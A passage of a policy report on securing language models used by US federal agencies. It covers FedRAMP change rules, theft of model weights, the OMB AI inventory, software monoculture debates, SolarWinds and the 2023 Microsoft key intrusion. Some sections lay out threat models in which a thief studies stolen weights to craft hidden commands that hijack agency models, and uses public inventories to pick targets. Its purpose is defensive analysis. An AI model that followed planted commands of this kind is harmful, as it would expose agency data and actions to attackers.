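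A new model automatically inherits the authorization of its environment, with "no separate FedRAMP audit per model", as Anthropic puts it. FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026) supports this. It lists adding models to an already approved AI service as an example of an "adaptive" change, provided that this exposes no federal data to new services. FedRAMP defines adaptive changes as those without substantive risks that need in-depth assessment. The provider verifies that the service still works and is still configured securely. It then has ten business days to notify its customers, with a short description of the change and a copy of its impact analysis.

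Suppose Anthropic releases a model on a Monday and it reaches an agency's menu on the Wednesday. The formal notice is due by the Wednesday two weeks later, and until then the agency's security office may know only what it has read in Anthropic's release notes. The procedure is much slower if the provider starts training on federal data, which FedRAMP calls a "transformative" change. The provider must then announce its plans 30 business days ahead, confirm them 10 business days ahead and report again afterwards. What FedRAMP looks at is whether federal data will go somewhere new. A new set of weights that handles the same data in the same place counts as a modest change, even though, as far as attacks are concerned, it may be a completely different model. (These rules become mandatory for Rev5 services in January 2027, with a grace period until June. Until then they are optional.)

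### When the theft happens outside the boundary

If a thief copied the weights of a commercial Claude model from a research network or an employee's machine, the logins, encryption and logs of Claude for Government would still work, and no agency data would have leaked. An assessor would correctly pass all of these controls. But the thief would have the same model that agency staff use, and could search it for weaknesses in private.

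Several rules come close to covering this case. The boundary rule includes resources that are "likely" to affect federal data, and FedRAMP defines "likely" as a reasonable degree of probability in context. A research cluster arguably meets this test, because a theft there makes it easier to attack the federal service and reach its data. The argument is stronger for tampering, because a file that an intruder altered on the cluster would later run inside the boundary. After a theft, the thief would still have to find a weakness and exploit it successfully. A provider that decides its own scope has little reason to accept the argument for theft, because it would then have to open its research network to federal assessors.

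If a boundary depends on something from another company, the provider has to document how it uses that resource, why it needs it, and what it has done to limit the effect on federal data. A cloud company that hosts another developer's model could describe the developer's security there, or could instead write that the model runs in isolation and cannot send data out. The second answer would adequately address the risk to federal data without disclosing who else has the model's weights.

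Supply-chain risk management looks more promising. Three of the supply-chain controls in SP 800-53 are relevant to a stolen model. SR-3 requires an organization to have a process for finding and correcting weaknesses in its supply chain. SR-6 requires it to review the risks of its suppliers at set intervals, and SR-8 requires it to have notification agreements with them, which can cover notice of a compromise. All three are in NIST's baseline for High systems. A cloud company that took them seriously could ask a model developer how it protects its weights and require it to report a theft.

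These controls, however, require a process and let the organization decide what is good enough. A host that reviews its supplier every year has met SR-6 regardless of how well the supplier protects its weights. Other controls in the family deal with counterfeit or altered components, and they suit tampering much better than theft. A host can calculate a checksum, a short number that changes if any part of a file changes, and compare it with the developer's. This exposes a file altered in transit but can't detect theft, because copying a file doesn't change it. The supply-chain controls also fit Claude for Government awkwardly, because Anthropic both makes the model and provides the application, so its research network belongs to the provider and not to a supplier.

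At IL4 and IL5, DISA does consider how far the system for managing the military service is connected to the provider's corporate network or general commercial service. This matters if an intruder tries to move from one to the other, but a thief who copies the model's weights from the corporate network doesn't need to make that move.

FedRAMP's vulnerability rules might apply later, once the thief has an attack. They cover flaws that a "payload" from the public internet can trigger, even on a machine not directly connected to it. A letter with a hidden command, which the tax agency's model reads, fits that description well. A provider that finds such a flaw has to deal with it. But a thief steals the weights to find flaws before the provider does, so this rule is likely to help only after an attack has succeeded. Incident reporting also depends on harm to federal customer data, and the weights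 are not federal customer data.

So the claim that every control can still pass is very nearly right. The supply-chain controls give a conscientious host grounds to ask questions, and an assessor might criticize a host that never asked. But none of these rules requires a developer to protect copies of a model outside the boundary to any particular standard.

### The case for leaving models out

Defenders of the present system can fairly say that FedRAMP exists to check whether an agency's data will be safe in someone else's data centre, not to vet AI models or their developers. Agencies run plenty of other software in authorized clouds without anyone certifying each program, and no assessor inspects the offices where a database company writes its code. On this view, FedRAMP has done what Congress asked if a model is stolen but the agency's files are not.

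They also have a practical argument about delay. Until 2026, providers had to request permission for significant changes, a process FedRAMP calls a "devastating bottleneck". Suppose a review of each model took two months, the time priority services had to complete the whole 20x process, and a developer released a model every two months. Agencies would then always be one model behind the public. The delay would not make a theft less harmful, because the older model would also have been on public sale. Thieves would have had longer to steal and study it, and the agency would still be using it after many other customers had moved on.

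Making changes easier also leads more agencies to share the same version of a service with commercial customers. FedRAMP's *Delivering Significant Change* (2026) describes the old permission rule as one of the largest historical incentives for building government-specific versions of cloud services, and presents its removal as a benefit. For most software it is a benefit, because agencies get repairs and new features sooner and the provider no longer has to maintain a neglected second version. With language models, the reform also makes an agency more likely to run exactly the weights that a thief would steal from the commercial service. The post shows no sign that FedRAMP considered this effect.

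The argument about delay is convincing against a security review of every model, but much weaker against a review of how a developer stores its weights. A company's secure storage, access lists and staff checks don't change each time it releases a model. An assessor could examine them once a year, on the same schedule as the data centre, and a new model would inherit the result just as it now inherits its host's authorization. The main obstacles are that the inspection would require extensive access to a private company's research, and that until recently nobody had written down what the assessor should look for.

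### Attempts to protect the weights themselves

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo and colleagues at RAND, a research institute that often works for the Defense Department, proposed such a standard. It defined five security levels by the attackers a developer should be able to withstand. Level 1 covers amateurs, and level 2 covers professionals who take whatever is easy to get. Level 3 covers criminal syndicates and insiders, which would include an engineer with legitimate access, like Linwei Ding at Google. Level 4 covers the routine operations of the most capable states, and level 5 covers their top-priority operations. RAND thought that protection against the most capable attackers would need much more investment over several years.

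RAND also advised developers to keep all copies of the weights on a small number of closely monitored systems. Selling to government makes this harder, because each separate region for sensitive or classified work needs its own copy. RAND's scale is advisory, and FedRAMP's rules on boundaries and changes do not use it.

NIST has been working on overlays, which agencies could apply more directly. An overlay is a set of controls selected from SP 800-53 and adjusted for a particular kind of system. NIST plans overlays for five uses of AI. Four are for organizations that use AI, and the fifth, for developers, is the one that could apply to a laboratory's own network. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* connects the developer overlay to earlier NIST guidance on which parts of a model are critical for security and how to protect them.

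Progress has been slow. NIST published a concept paper in August 2025 and hoped to release a first public draft early in the fiscal year starting that October. In January 2026 it released an annotated outline, NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026), for predictive AI, meaning systems that sort or forecast, such as software that screens job applications. The project's page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, shows nothing later except its new name, which NIST adopted on 20 October 2026 after an executive order told agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". NIST has not yet published even an outline of the overlay for language-model assistants or the one for developers. Both will be optional, since NIST says organizations may use "as many – or as few" of the suggestions as they like. They would bind a developer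 only if FedRAMP, an agency or a contract required them.

Congress has gone further for the Defense Department. Section 1513 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, requires the Secretary of Defense to develop a security framework for the AI that the department acquires. The text, in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), lists theft among the risks to cover and model weights among the things to protect. Security must be proportional to the danger that theft or tampering would pose. The strictest requirements, for the most capable systems, must provide protection similar to that of national security systems, a legal category that includes intelligence and military command systems. This is similar in aim to the top of RAND's scale. The secretary must then write the framework's requirements into procurement rules for every contractor that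 develops, deploys, stores or hosts such AI for the department.

The section's effect depends largely on whether it covers the other copies of a shared model. It seems to, because the definition includes the source code, the training data and the other components involved in developing the system. Developers keep most of these on their own networks and never deliver them, and Congress would hardly have listed them if it meant to protect only what the department receives. On this reading, a developer would have to guard the weights wherever it keeps them. A contractor could still argue that the department acquired only the copy in its own cloud region, and the act does say that requirements should be "narrowly tailored" where practicable.

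The framework may still turn out weak. The secretary must weigh its benefits against the cost of slowing AI development, which gives a reluctant department an easy justification for light rules. The act sets no date for the framework or for the contract rules. It requires only a status update to the congressional defense committees within 180 days (by 16 June 2026), which the department need not publish. *CMMC for AI?* (2026), a January alert from the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes the framework as still to be developed.

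Two neighbouring sections cover the department's own use of AI. Section 1512 requires a security policy for all AI in the department, covering risks such as poisoned training data, jailbreaks (wording that gets a model to ignore its safeguards) and unauthorized access, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. Section 1533 requires a new team to produce, by June 2027, a framework for assessing AI models that includes testing procedures and security requirements, according to WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025). This is the closest the government has come to examining models as well as their hosts.

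Section 1513 binds only companies with defense contracts, but it could also benefit civilian users of a shared model. If a developer protects its weights to a military standard everywhere it keeps them, a tax agency or hospital using the same model gains as much as military staff do. The cost might instead lead the developer to train a separate model for the department, guard that one closely and leave the security of the commercial weights unchanged. The department would then rely less on models it shares with the public, and civilian agencies would be no safer than before.

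## The federal inventory of AI uses

If a developer discovers that a model's weights were stolen, it can warn the agencies that buy from it directly. But it may not know which other agencies use the model through a cloud company or another firm's software, so the government would have to identify them itself. The government's best public source is a yearly inventory in which civilian agencies describe how they use AI. The government created the inventory for transparency and policy coordination, and the form has no field for naming the model.

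### What agencies must report

The inventory requirement began with an executive order in December 2020, and Congress made it law in 2022 in the Advancing American AI Act. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, issues the instructions. Its rules for the 2025 edition are in *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025).

The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies don't have to submit an inventory. Other agencies leave out AI that is part of a national security system, along with most basic and applied research. The Defense Department does have to tell OMB when it waives a required safeguard for a risky use of AI, and only the intelligence agencies are exempt from that requirement. But a list of waivers doesn't show which models the armed forces run, so readers can't tell from the inventory whether a tax office and a military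 command use the same model.

Each entry has up to 23 fields, including the system's purpose, outputs and stage of development, whether it involves personal information, the name of the authorized system it belongs to and, "if applicable", the vendor's name. Nine more fields cover testing, monitoring and appeals for deployed systems that an agency classes as high-impact, meaning that their output is the principal basis for an important decision. OMB doesn't ask which model a system uses, but an agency can mention it in a free-text answer.

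Agencies may report 20 common uses in bulk, including drafting documents, summarizing reports and generating code. For these they give the product and a rough number of licences. For example, the US International Trade Commission's *2025 Inventory of AI Use Cases* (2026) lists Microsoft's M365 Copilot for drafting documents, with 1 to 100 licences.

Each agency sends its full inventory to OMB and posts a public version on its website. An agency may withhold details that the law protects from disclosure, but it must publish the rest of the entry. It may not withhold anything just to avoid embarrassment.

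### The totals and the counting rules

Agencies reported 3,611 uses for 2025. FedScoop's *The US government’s annual tally of AI uses is on its way* gives 2,133 for 2024 and roughly 700 for 2023. Growth in 2025 was therefore 69%, which matches the figure in Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives 105% because it starts from 1,757, which is close to the 2024 total OMB first published, before late submissions raised it. Brookings counts 41 agencies and GovExec counts 56. The larger figure may include agencies with no individual uses to report.

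Some of the growth comes from changes in reporting. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that NASA's entries rose from 18 to 425. A NASA spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency had begun to include research and development uses, with no major change in what it did. Without NASA, the total grew by 51%. The Trump administration also replaced the earlier "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" categories with a single high-impact category, which has a narrower test. The share of entries in the riskier group fell from 16.5% to 12.3%.

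Many entries describe systems that are not yet in use or have been retired. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an independent site's breakdown of OMB's data file, counts 1,040 deployed systems and 440 pilots. Another 1,479 were still in development or being bought, 314 had been retired, and the remaining 338 could not be placed in any of these groups. A theft would immediately concern the deployed and pilot systems, which make up somewhat under half of the list.

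Agencies also comply unevenly. The Small Business Administration published its first inventory in March 2026, more than three years after the law required one, according to FedScoop's *SBA behind the eightball on AI use case reporting, GAO finds*.

### Looking for Claude

Anthropic is a good test case because in February 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to stop using its products, and reporters tried to work out which agencies were affected. *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting* reports that about half of the 20 agencies whose 2025 disclosures FedScoop reviewed mentioned Claude or Anthropic at least once. FedScoop considered this almost certainly an undercount. After OMB published the combined file, GovExec found 25 uses that involved Claude, most of them at the State Department and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), and 102 that ran on some version of Microsoft's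 Copilot.

The 25 entries make up 0.7% of the 3,611 in the inventory. Many of the others certainly don't involve Claude, because the inventory also covers face recognition, licence-plate readers and body scanners. It is harder to classify the entries that could involve a language model but don't indicate which one.

AI Analytics' *The vendor field, exactly as agencies reported it* shows that agencies left the vendor field blank for 330 of the 445 high-impact uses. At least 113 of the other 115 entries don't mention Anthropic. Four of those 113 list Amazon or Palantir, two companies through which agencies have bought Claude, without naming a model. These four may well not involve Claude (one is a Labor Department tool for removing personal information). Another eleven have only a placeholder, such as "AI Service Provider" or "Law Enforcement Sensitive". Four mention OpenAI, including two Social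 Security tools that also list Microsoft. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) has almost half of the high-impact uses and gave a vendor for at most two of them.

For high-impact uses, the field that should identify the supplier is empty in about three-quarters of cases and hardly ever names the developer of a language model. These figures are weak evidence of how much agencies depend on Anthropic, since many of the blanks will be for older kinds of AI. But they do show that OMB could not determine the extent of that dependence from this field.

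The ban also revealed uses missing from the public inventory. A Treasury spokesman told FedScoop that roughly 100 of the department's engineers had been using Anthropic's products for coding, but Treasury's disclosure doesn't mention Claude. Agencies can report some uses, including coding, in bulk, which may explain the omission.

HHS, which reported more uses than any other agency, immediately shut off its staff's general access to Claude. It then told the chief information officers of its divisions to start planning, focusing on "understanding dependencies and identifying potential alternatives". This suggests that HHS did not have a complete internal record of where it used each model. The order gave agencies six months to remove Claude, but they might have far less time between a theft and the first attack.

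### What a complete list would still miss

Even if every agency filled in every field correctly, the number of entries for a model would be a poor measure of how much the government depends on it.

Some of the dependence is indirect, through other companies' products. The VA reported that its Cybersecurity Operations Center used a product from Andesite AI, which reached Claude Sonnet through Amazon's Bedrock service. OMB requires agencies to report AI embedded in other software, but not what that AI is built on, so FedScoop could trace this use only because the VA volunteered the information.

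Most inventory entries don't show how the agency obtained the system. Brookings found that contractors, alone or with agency staff, developed about 63% of the systems in the more than 1,600 entries that do. The inventory probably leaves out cases where a contractor's programmers use Claude to write code for an agency, because the agency itself isn't using the model. An attack on the contractor's copy could still put a flaw into the agency's software.

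The same name can also cover different versions of a model. The VA's entry lists "Claude Sonnet", which is a series of models with different weights. NASA was more precise and listed Sonnet 3.5 for two chatbots, but Anthropic had released several newer Sonnets by the time agencies filed. Either NASA was still using an old model or its entry was out of date. If a thief had stolen a newer Sonnet, NASA would have some protection if it was still using 3.5, but might have none if it had switched to a newer version.

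The number of users per entry varies widely. VA GPT, the VA's internal chatbot, has over 95,000 users, according to FedTech's *Amid Historic Staffing Lows, AI Augments Federal Workers* (2026), while one of the chatbots in NASA's inventory was still only planned. Both would count equally in a tally of entries. Large deployments are common. An OMB official said in April 2026 that more than three-quarters of the largest agencies had reported giving a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees.

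Agencies may also converge on one supplier without intending to. Brock Webb studied the inventory entries of the main federal statistical agencies and found that 46% of their purchased AI uses relied on a single vendor's products. He attributes this to the timing of FedRAMP authorizations, not to a deliberate choice. If he is right, the first company to gain accreditation can become a dependency shared by a whole group of agencies.

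### What a useful register would hold

A register designed for model theft would record the facts that determine whether a stolen model puts each office at risk, along with what that office could use instead.

| Information needed | Closest field in the 2025 inventory | Use after a theft |
|---|---|---|
| Model and exact version | Vendor's name, if applicable | Shows who runs the stolen weights or a close variant |
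| Host | Name of the authorized system | Shows who can replace the model or add a filter |
| Sources of the text it reads | None | Shows whether outsiders can reach it |
| Data it can reach | Whether personal information is involved | Shows what an attacker could obtain |
| Tools it can operate | Free-text description of outputs | Shows what an attacker could make it do |
| Fallback | Whether a fail-safe limits harm (deployed high-impact uses only) | Shows whether the office can switch the model off |

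A system can stop safely and still leave an office unable to do its work, so the fail-safe question doesn't really cover fallbacks. The State Department's internal chatbot, StateChat, ran on several models, so staff could keep using it after officials removed Claude. An agency could record this kind of fallback in one line.

Software engineers already have a format for the first row. A software bill of materials lists the components in a program, including components inside other components. It became a federal priority in 2021. The discovery late that year of a serious flaw in Log4j, a free logging tool built into thousands of products, left many organizations searching for weeks to find where they were running it. The minimum fields that the Commerce Department published in 2021 include the supplier, the component's name, its version and its relationship to other components. If Andesite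 had to supply such a list naming Claude Sonnet and its version number, the VA would not need to investigate.

AI bills of materials extend software bills of materials to models. CycloneDX and SPDX, the two main formats for software lists, have both added fields for a model's training data, training method and known limitations. CycloneDX can also record which earlier model a new one derives from. If a model is stolen, this ancestry matters more than the other fields because it helps indicate how well an attack prepared on the stolen base model might work on versions trained further from it.

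These lists have two weaknesses for this purpose. A supplier can describe a model but doesn't know which files an agency has connected to it or what staff would do without it, so the agency would have to add the lower rows of the table itself. A list can also go out of date overnight if the host of a cloud service changes the model, whereas a list for installed software stays correct until someone installs an update. The customer never receives the weights, so it can't check the host's list against them.

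The closest existing rule, which OMB issued in December 2025, tells agencies to make sure that the language models they buy are truthful and ideologically neutral. According to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* (2026), a vendor that sells another company's model may have to disclose the filters, standing instructions and fine-tuning it has added. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so these disclosures could give contracting officers some of the information they would need after a theft, although the rule is about political bias. Compliance may be patchy, however. In its October 2026 templates for applying the rule, the Defense Department acknowledges that what a contractor can provide will depend on its relationship with the model's developer. The rule also doesn't bind national security systems, although OMB encourages agencies to apply it to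 them where practicable.

### Whether a register would guide attackers

An attacker with a stolen model could use the public inventory to choose targets. The VA's entry shows that this objection to publishing it is reasonable. The entry identifies the model family, the host and the job, which is to review possible security incidents. A system with that job has to read material that intruders produce, such as suspicious emails or traces in logs. Someone who had stolen the right version of Sonnet would learn from the entry that the VA's security staff relied on that model and that an attacker could probably send it text.

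Secrecy would protect the agencies less than this suggests, because vendors and officials already announce many of these deployments. An attacker can also send the same malicious passage to a hundred agencies without knowing which are vulnerable. But each failed attempt may alert somebody, and a public register would let the attacker avoid most failures. The version number and the list of tools would help an attacker most, and they are also the details the public needs least.

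OMB's rules already allow a compromise, because OMB sees more than the public does and agencies can publish an entry with sensitive details removed. Immigration and Customs Enforcement, for instance, lists several face-recognition systems but withholds the vendors' names. Agencies could likewise send OMB the model, version, data and tools, and publish only the purpose and the supplier. OMB could then release totals, such as the number of agencies that use a given model to answer letters from the public. Congress would see how concentrated the government's use had become without attackers learning which offices to target.

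Outsiders would find it harder to check a confidential register. Reporters and researchers found many of the gaps described above because they could read the lists, and agencies have done poor work even under public scrutiny. A secret register could be just as incomplete, and nobody outside would know until the government needed it. It would also be valuable to a thief, because anyone who stole both the register and the model weights would have a list of targets with their weak points. OMB could reduce that risk by leaving the details with each agency and requiring it to answer within a day, when asked, whether it runs a particular model and what that model can access.

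## The software monoculture dispute, SolarWinds and the stolen Microsoft key

OMB could learn from such a register that a hundred agencies run the same model, but not whether that is worse than having them spread over five models. Security specialists have disputed the same point about operating systems since at least 2003. Government dependence on one supplier has also let attackers into several agencies at once, through SolarWinds' software in 2020 and through Microsoft's email service in 2023. Neither attack involved an AI model, and both only partly resemble a theft of model weights.

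### The argument against a single platform

In farming, a monoculture is a field planted with one crop, which a single disease can destroy. *CyberInsecurity* (2003), by Geer, Pfleeger and five other security specialists, applied the idea to computers. It criticized Microsoft, whose Windows made up 94% of the consumer client software sold in the United States in 2002.

They argued that an attack can threaten a whole society in two ways. It can hit something unique and indispensable, such as the computers that handle emergency calls. A country can protect these because they are few enough to concentrate people and money on. Or the attack can spread by itself from machine to machine, which they called cascade failure. The worms Nimda and Slammer, programs that copy themselves across a network, spread very fast because nearly every machine they reached had the same flaws. Spare machines protect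 well against random breakdowns, but a worm can take over the spares too, so only a mixture of different systems limits the damage.

Repairs often came too late. Microsoft's patch for the flaw that Slammer used was six months old when the worm appeared. Many users didn't know how to install patches, and operators of critical systems were afraid that a hasty one would break something. Customers also found it hard to leave, because Microsoft tied its programs closely to Windows and a firm whose partners all used Office had to use Office too. (The paper's estimate that Windows had 15 to 35 times as many flaws as its competitors is very rough. It assumes that flaws increase with the square of the amount of code.)

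Geer and colleagues proposed that no operating system should run on more than half the machines in a government or a critical industry. They also wanted Microsoft to publish its interfaces and offer Office on rival systems, so that customers could switch. Governments would start with their own computers.

InternetNews' *Diversity Not the Answer to Monoculture Computing* pointed out that the paper's publisher was a trade group that had criticized Microsoft before. That is a reason to be careful with the paper's remedies. But its lead author, Geer, lost his job as chief technology officer of the consulting firm @Stake after the paper came out, according to eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006).

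Only part of this argument carries over to AI models. A post on the technology blog Freedom to Tinker (2004) gives two reasons why common products suffer more from viruses: they attract more attackers, and an infection spreads faster when the next machine probably runs the same product. A model that many agencies use also attracts more attackers. But text that hijacks the tax agency's model doesn't normally spread to the hospital's by itself, so the attacker has to send it there. This could change if agencies let their models write to one another. The developer that holds the weights is more like the emergency-call computers, a rare and valuable target that someone can guard.

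### The replies

Much of the opposition was about cost. In a printed exchange, Geer and Aucsmith's *Monoculture* (2003), Aucsmith replied that organizations standardize to save money on buying, running and maintaining computers. He pointed out that an airline does not try to own as many types of aircraft as possible to protect itself against a design defect that grounds one of them. RedMonk (2003), an industry analyst firm, added that a company with two operating systems has to watch for flaws in both.

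In June 2004 Geer debated Scott Charney, Microsoft's chief security strategist, at a computing conference. Charney said that Windows machines already varied more than people thought, and that splitting the market evenly between two systems would be expensive and do little good. Attackers would learn to hit both, or could do enough damage by hitting one. The Slammer worm had caused great disruption even though it affected less than 0.2% of the machines on the internet. According to CITP Blog's *Monoculture Debate*, by the Princeton computer scientist Ed Felten, most of the audience sided with Geer before and after the debate, though by a smaller margin after. Felten voted for both men. He thought that monoculture was dangerous and that its critics had no convincing remedy.

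A reader of the blog took Charney's point further. If a worm can clog the internet by infecting only a few percent of all machines, the reader argued, a world divided among three systems is about three times as vulnerable, because a bad flaw in any one of them would be enough. Felten conceded that this might be true of attacks that flood the network, but he thought diversity would probably help a little against attacks that wipe disks.

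The example of the three offices showed a similar trade-off for stolen models. Using several models helps a spy who wants a document that all the offices hold, since one weak model is enough, but it hinders an attacker who wants to disrupt all the offices in the same week. The choice between one model and several therefore depends partly on whether a government fears spying or disruption more.

Bradner (2004) called the monoculture warning "accurate but irrelevant". If an organization used ten unrelated operating systems, a flaw in one would threaten only about a tenth of its machines, but he thought it nearly impossible to find more than three. Buyers of leading closed models also have few unrelated options. The Defense Department's 2025 contracts are with four developers, and a special edition from one of them adds no diversity if it shares a base model with the public version.

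In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010), Bruce Schneier, one of the original paper's seven authors, still considered identical systems dangerous but thought the paper had made too much of the comparison with crops. The Storm worm had reached at most 10 million of more than a billion possible victims, because machines with the same operating system still differ in their settings, firewalls and antivirus programs. He also thought that one system set up by experts was far safer than two set up by less expert staff. In his view, two systems were little better than one, and a network with both was open to attacks on either.

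The most useful contribution for a government came from an October 2007 workshop for the US Air Force, which was about to require almost identical software on all its new desktop computers. The workshop's report, Schneider's *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (2008), classified attacks by whose mistake they exploit. Configuration attacks exploit mistakes by the person who set up the computer, and technology attacks exploit mistakes by the people who wrote the software. (Trust attacks, a third class, exploit wrong assumptions about which other machines are safe.) A standard setup prepared by experts reduces configuration mistakes, which the participants believed were the most common openings for attackers at the time, although they had no data on this. But it makes technology attacks worse, because everyone has the same flawed software. The participants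 advised the Air Force to go ahead with the standard setup and to expect attackers to turn to technology attacks.

This reasoning applies well to a standard AI assistant for government. If experts chose the permissions carefully, fewer agencies would let a model approve payments or open sensitive files without good reason. But an attack prepared on stolen weights exploits the model itself, and standardization makes such attacks more valuable. The patching argument is weaker for models than for Windows, because the provider of a hosted model maintains it for all its customers. An agency would still need another contract for each additional model, and staff would have to test the model and write instructions for it.

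The workshop also recommended artificial diversity, which is meant to keep the savings of a single product without giving everyone the same weaknesses. Windows Vista, then Microsoft's newest system, loaded parts of itself at random positions in memory. An attack written for one arrangement would usually crash the program on another machine instead of taking control of it. The protection could fail by chance, and when it worked it could cause outages, which a military command may not be able to tolerate. Birman and Schneider (2009) nevertheless considered a monoculture with automated diversity a very sensible defence in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*. Geer told eWeek that Microsoft's direction gave him a sense of "total vindication".

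This trick does not work for a model's weights, because moving them around in memory doesn't change the calculation, and the model responds to a malicious passage in the same way. A developer would have to train a somewhat different version for each customer. Even that might not be enough, since researchers have found that independently written programs can fail on the same inputs.

In the opening speech of the 2004 debate, Geer also said that a monoculture was avoidable, but that avoiding it from where computing then stood was "neither cheap nor easy" (Geer, 2004, *Is an Operating System Monoculture a Threat to Security?*). Windows had been dominant for years by then. Most agencies adopted language models only recently, so keeping a second model available should be cheaper now than after they have built their procedures around one.

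### CrowdStrike and the missing measure

The dispute revived in July 2024, after the security company CrowdStrike accidentally sent a defective update to computers running Falcon, its intrusion-detection program. Windows machines that received it showed an error screen and locked their users out. Linux and Mac computers kept working. The Congressional Research Service's *The July 19th Global IT Outages* cites Microsoft's estimate that 8.5 million systems were affected, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Airlines grounded planes, and hospitals could not open medical records. An insurer put the losses of Fortune 500 companies at $5.4 billion, according to ProMarket. The trade association NetChoice cites a FedScoop count of at least a dozen federal departments and agencies that had trouble.

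Lina Khan, then head of the Federal Trade Commission, wrote that such incidents show how concentration "can create fragile systems". The digital-rights group EFF (2024) wanted antitrust enforcers to start with how IT vendors lock in their customers. NetChoice pointed to Microsoft's 85% share of federal productivity software, but that figure explains little about this outage, which affected less than 1% of Windows machines. The monoculture that failed was the much smaller group of Windows computers running Falcon. Many belonged to airlines and hospitals that could not do without them, so the failure of a small share of machines caused enormous disruption, as Charney had said of Slammer.

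The accident also shows the risk of emergency repairs, because a supplier that can send a repair to all its customers within hours can send a fault just as fast. If a developer learned of a theft and hurriedly replaced the model in every agency, the thief's advantage would shrink, but an error in the untested replacement would appear in every agency at once.

There is no agreed way to measure how uniform the government's computing is. The Air Force workshop said in 2007 that there was no principled method for comparing a uniform design with a mixed one. Much later, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law found that people still mostly identified monocultures by intuition, without a measurement or threshold. The center ran an exercise in which a team playing Chinese state-sponsored hackers attacked two government agencies with different degrees of uniformity. It then recommended that NIST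 define the types of monoculture and ways to measure the risk, that the National Cyber Director have agencies identify where monocultures exist, and that Congress investigate.

An AI version of the 2003 paper's 50% ceiling would have to apply to base models rather than products, so the gaps in OMB's inventory would currently make it impossible to enforce.

### SolarWinds: exposure and compromise

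Federal agencies widely used Orion, network monitoring and management software from the Texas company SolarWinds. Intruders had broken into the company's own network as early as January 2019, and the government later identified them as Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service. *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, describes what they did inside the network.

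The attackers first inserted some test code into Orion. In February 2020 they put a backdoor, a hidden means of access, in a file that SolarWinds then shipped with several updates. Customers could download these updates from late March to early June. SolarWinds did not know the backdoor was there, and customers who followed the standard security advice to update promptly installed it.

The backdoor stayed dormant for about two weeks to avoid detection. Then it collected information about the host system and, on some customers' networks, connected to computers the intruders controlled. The intruders used this information to choose which customers to pursue. They sent those customers more malware and used legitimate accounts to keep their access for months. The security company FireEye discovered a breach of its own systems in November 2020, and the campaign became public the following month.

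SolarWinds estimated that nearly 18,000 customers could have received an altered update, and that the intruders compromised fewer than 100. That is less than 0.6% of the potentially exposed customers. An earlier GAO summary makes the stronger claim that the 18,000 did receive the update. A National Security Council official counted nine federal agencies among the victims.

The gap is so wide because the intruders had to choose. Going through a network takes time and skilled people, and every additional victim might discover the operation. Most of the exposed customers were of no interest to them. This is less reassuring for government agencies, because the intruders selected victims for their intelligence value, and an exposed ministry must have been far more likely to be chosen than an exposed furniture company. The number of victims was also small because this attacker wanted intelligence.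 GAO notes that the same access would have allowed much more destructive operations. An attacker preparing for a war might have used every backdoor at once.

Exposure alone also created work for agencies. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued an emergency directive, and the 24 major federal agencies had to report the steps they had taken in response to the threat, whether or not anyone had used the backdoor to enter their systems.

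A stolen model would likewise expose every agency that runs it, though the thief would probably attack only some of them. The share attacked could be higher than with SolarWinds, because a thief who has found text that manipulates the model can send it to a hundred offices with little extra effort. But each successful attack could gain the thief much less, because SolarWinds' Orion software managed whole networks, while many agency models only summarize documents.

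SolarWinds is a weak precedent for the theft of model weights and a much better one for tampering, because the intruders changed the product. Customers had the malicious file on their own machines, where an investigator could find it, and the backdoor had to send messages out. Stealing weights changes nothing at the agencies, so an investigator there would find no trace until the thief sent an attack.

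The other incident in GAO's report is closer to theft. In March 2021 Microsoft disclosed that attackers were using previously unknown flaws in Exchange Server, email software that organizations ran on their own machines. Attackers had been using the flaws since at least January, and about 400,000 customers worldwide were at risk. The White House later blamed hackers affiliated with China's Ministry of State Security. The flaws were already in the 2013, 2016 and 2019 versions of the software, and the hackers had not altered Microsoft's product.

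A weakness found using stolen weights would likewise be in the product from the start, affect everyone who ran that model, and be known to the attacker before the developer. Exchange Server customers could install a patch, but it did not remove intruders who had already broken in and set up a means of remote control. Replacing a hijacked model also wouldn't undo its past actions, and the agency would still have to find any false refunds it had approved or files it had sent out.

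### How a consumer key opened government mail

Microsoft runs Exchange Online, its hosted email service, in its own data centres. When someone logs in, Microsoft's identity system issues a token, a piece of data that identifies the user to the mail servers. The system signs each token with a secret key, and the servers check the signature. Anyone who has the key can make a valid token for another user without knowing that user's password.

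Microsoft used separate keys for consumers and for organizations, so a consumer key should never have opened a government mailbox. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) explains how one did. The Board was a federal body with members from government and industry. It attributed the intrusion to Storm-0558, a hacking group associated with the Chinese government.

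Storm-0558 had obtained a consumer key that Microsoft created in 2016 and had meant to retire in March 2021. Microsoft replaced organizations' keys automatically but consumer keys by hand. In 2021 it stopped replacing consumer keys after the manual process led to a major outage, so the old key remained valid. At customers' request, Microsoft had also provided one place where their software could look up the current keys of both kinds, but it did not properly update the code that told them apart. As a result, some applications, including email, accepted either kind. The key and this flaw allowed the group to open essentially any Exchange Online mailbox in the world.

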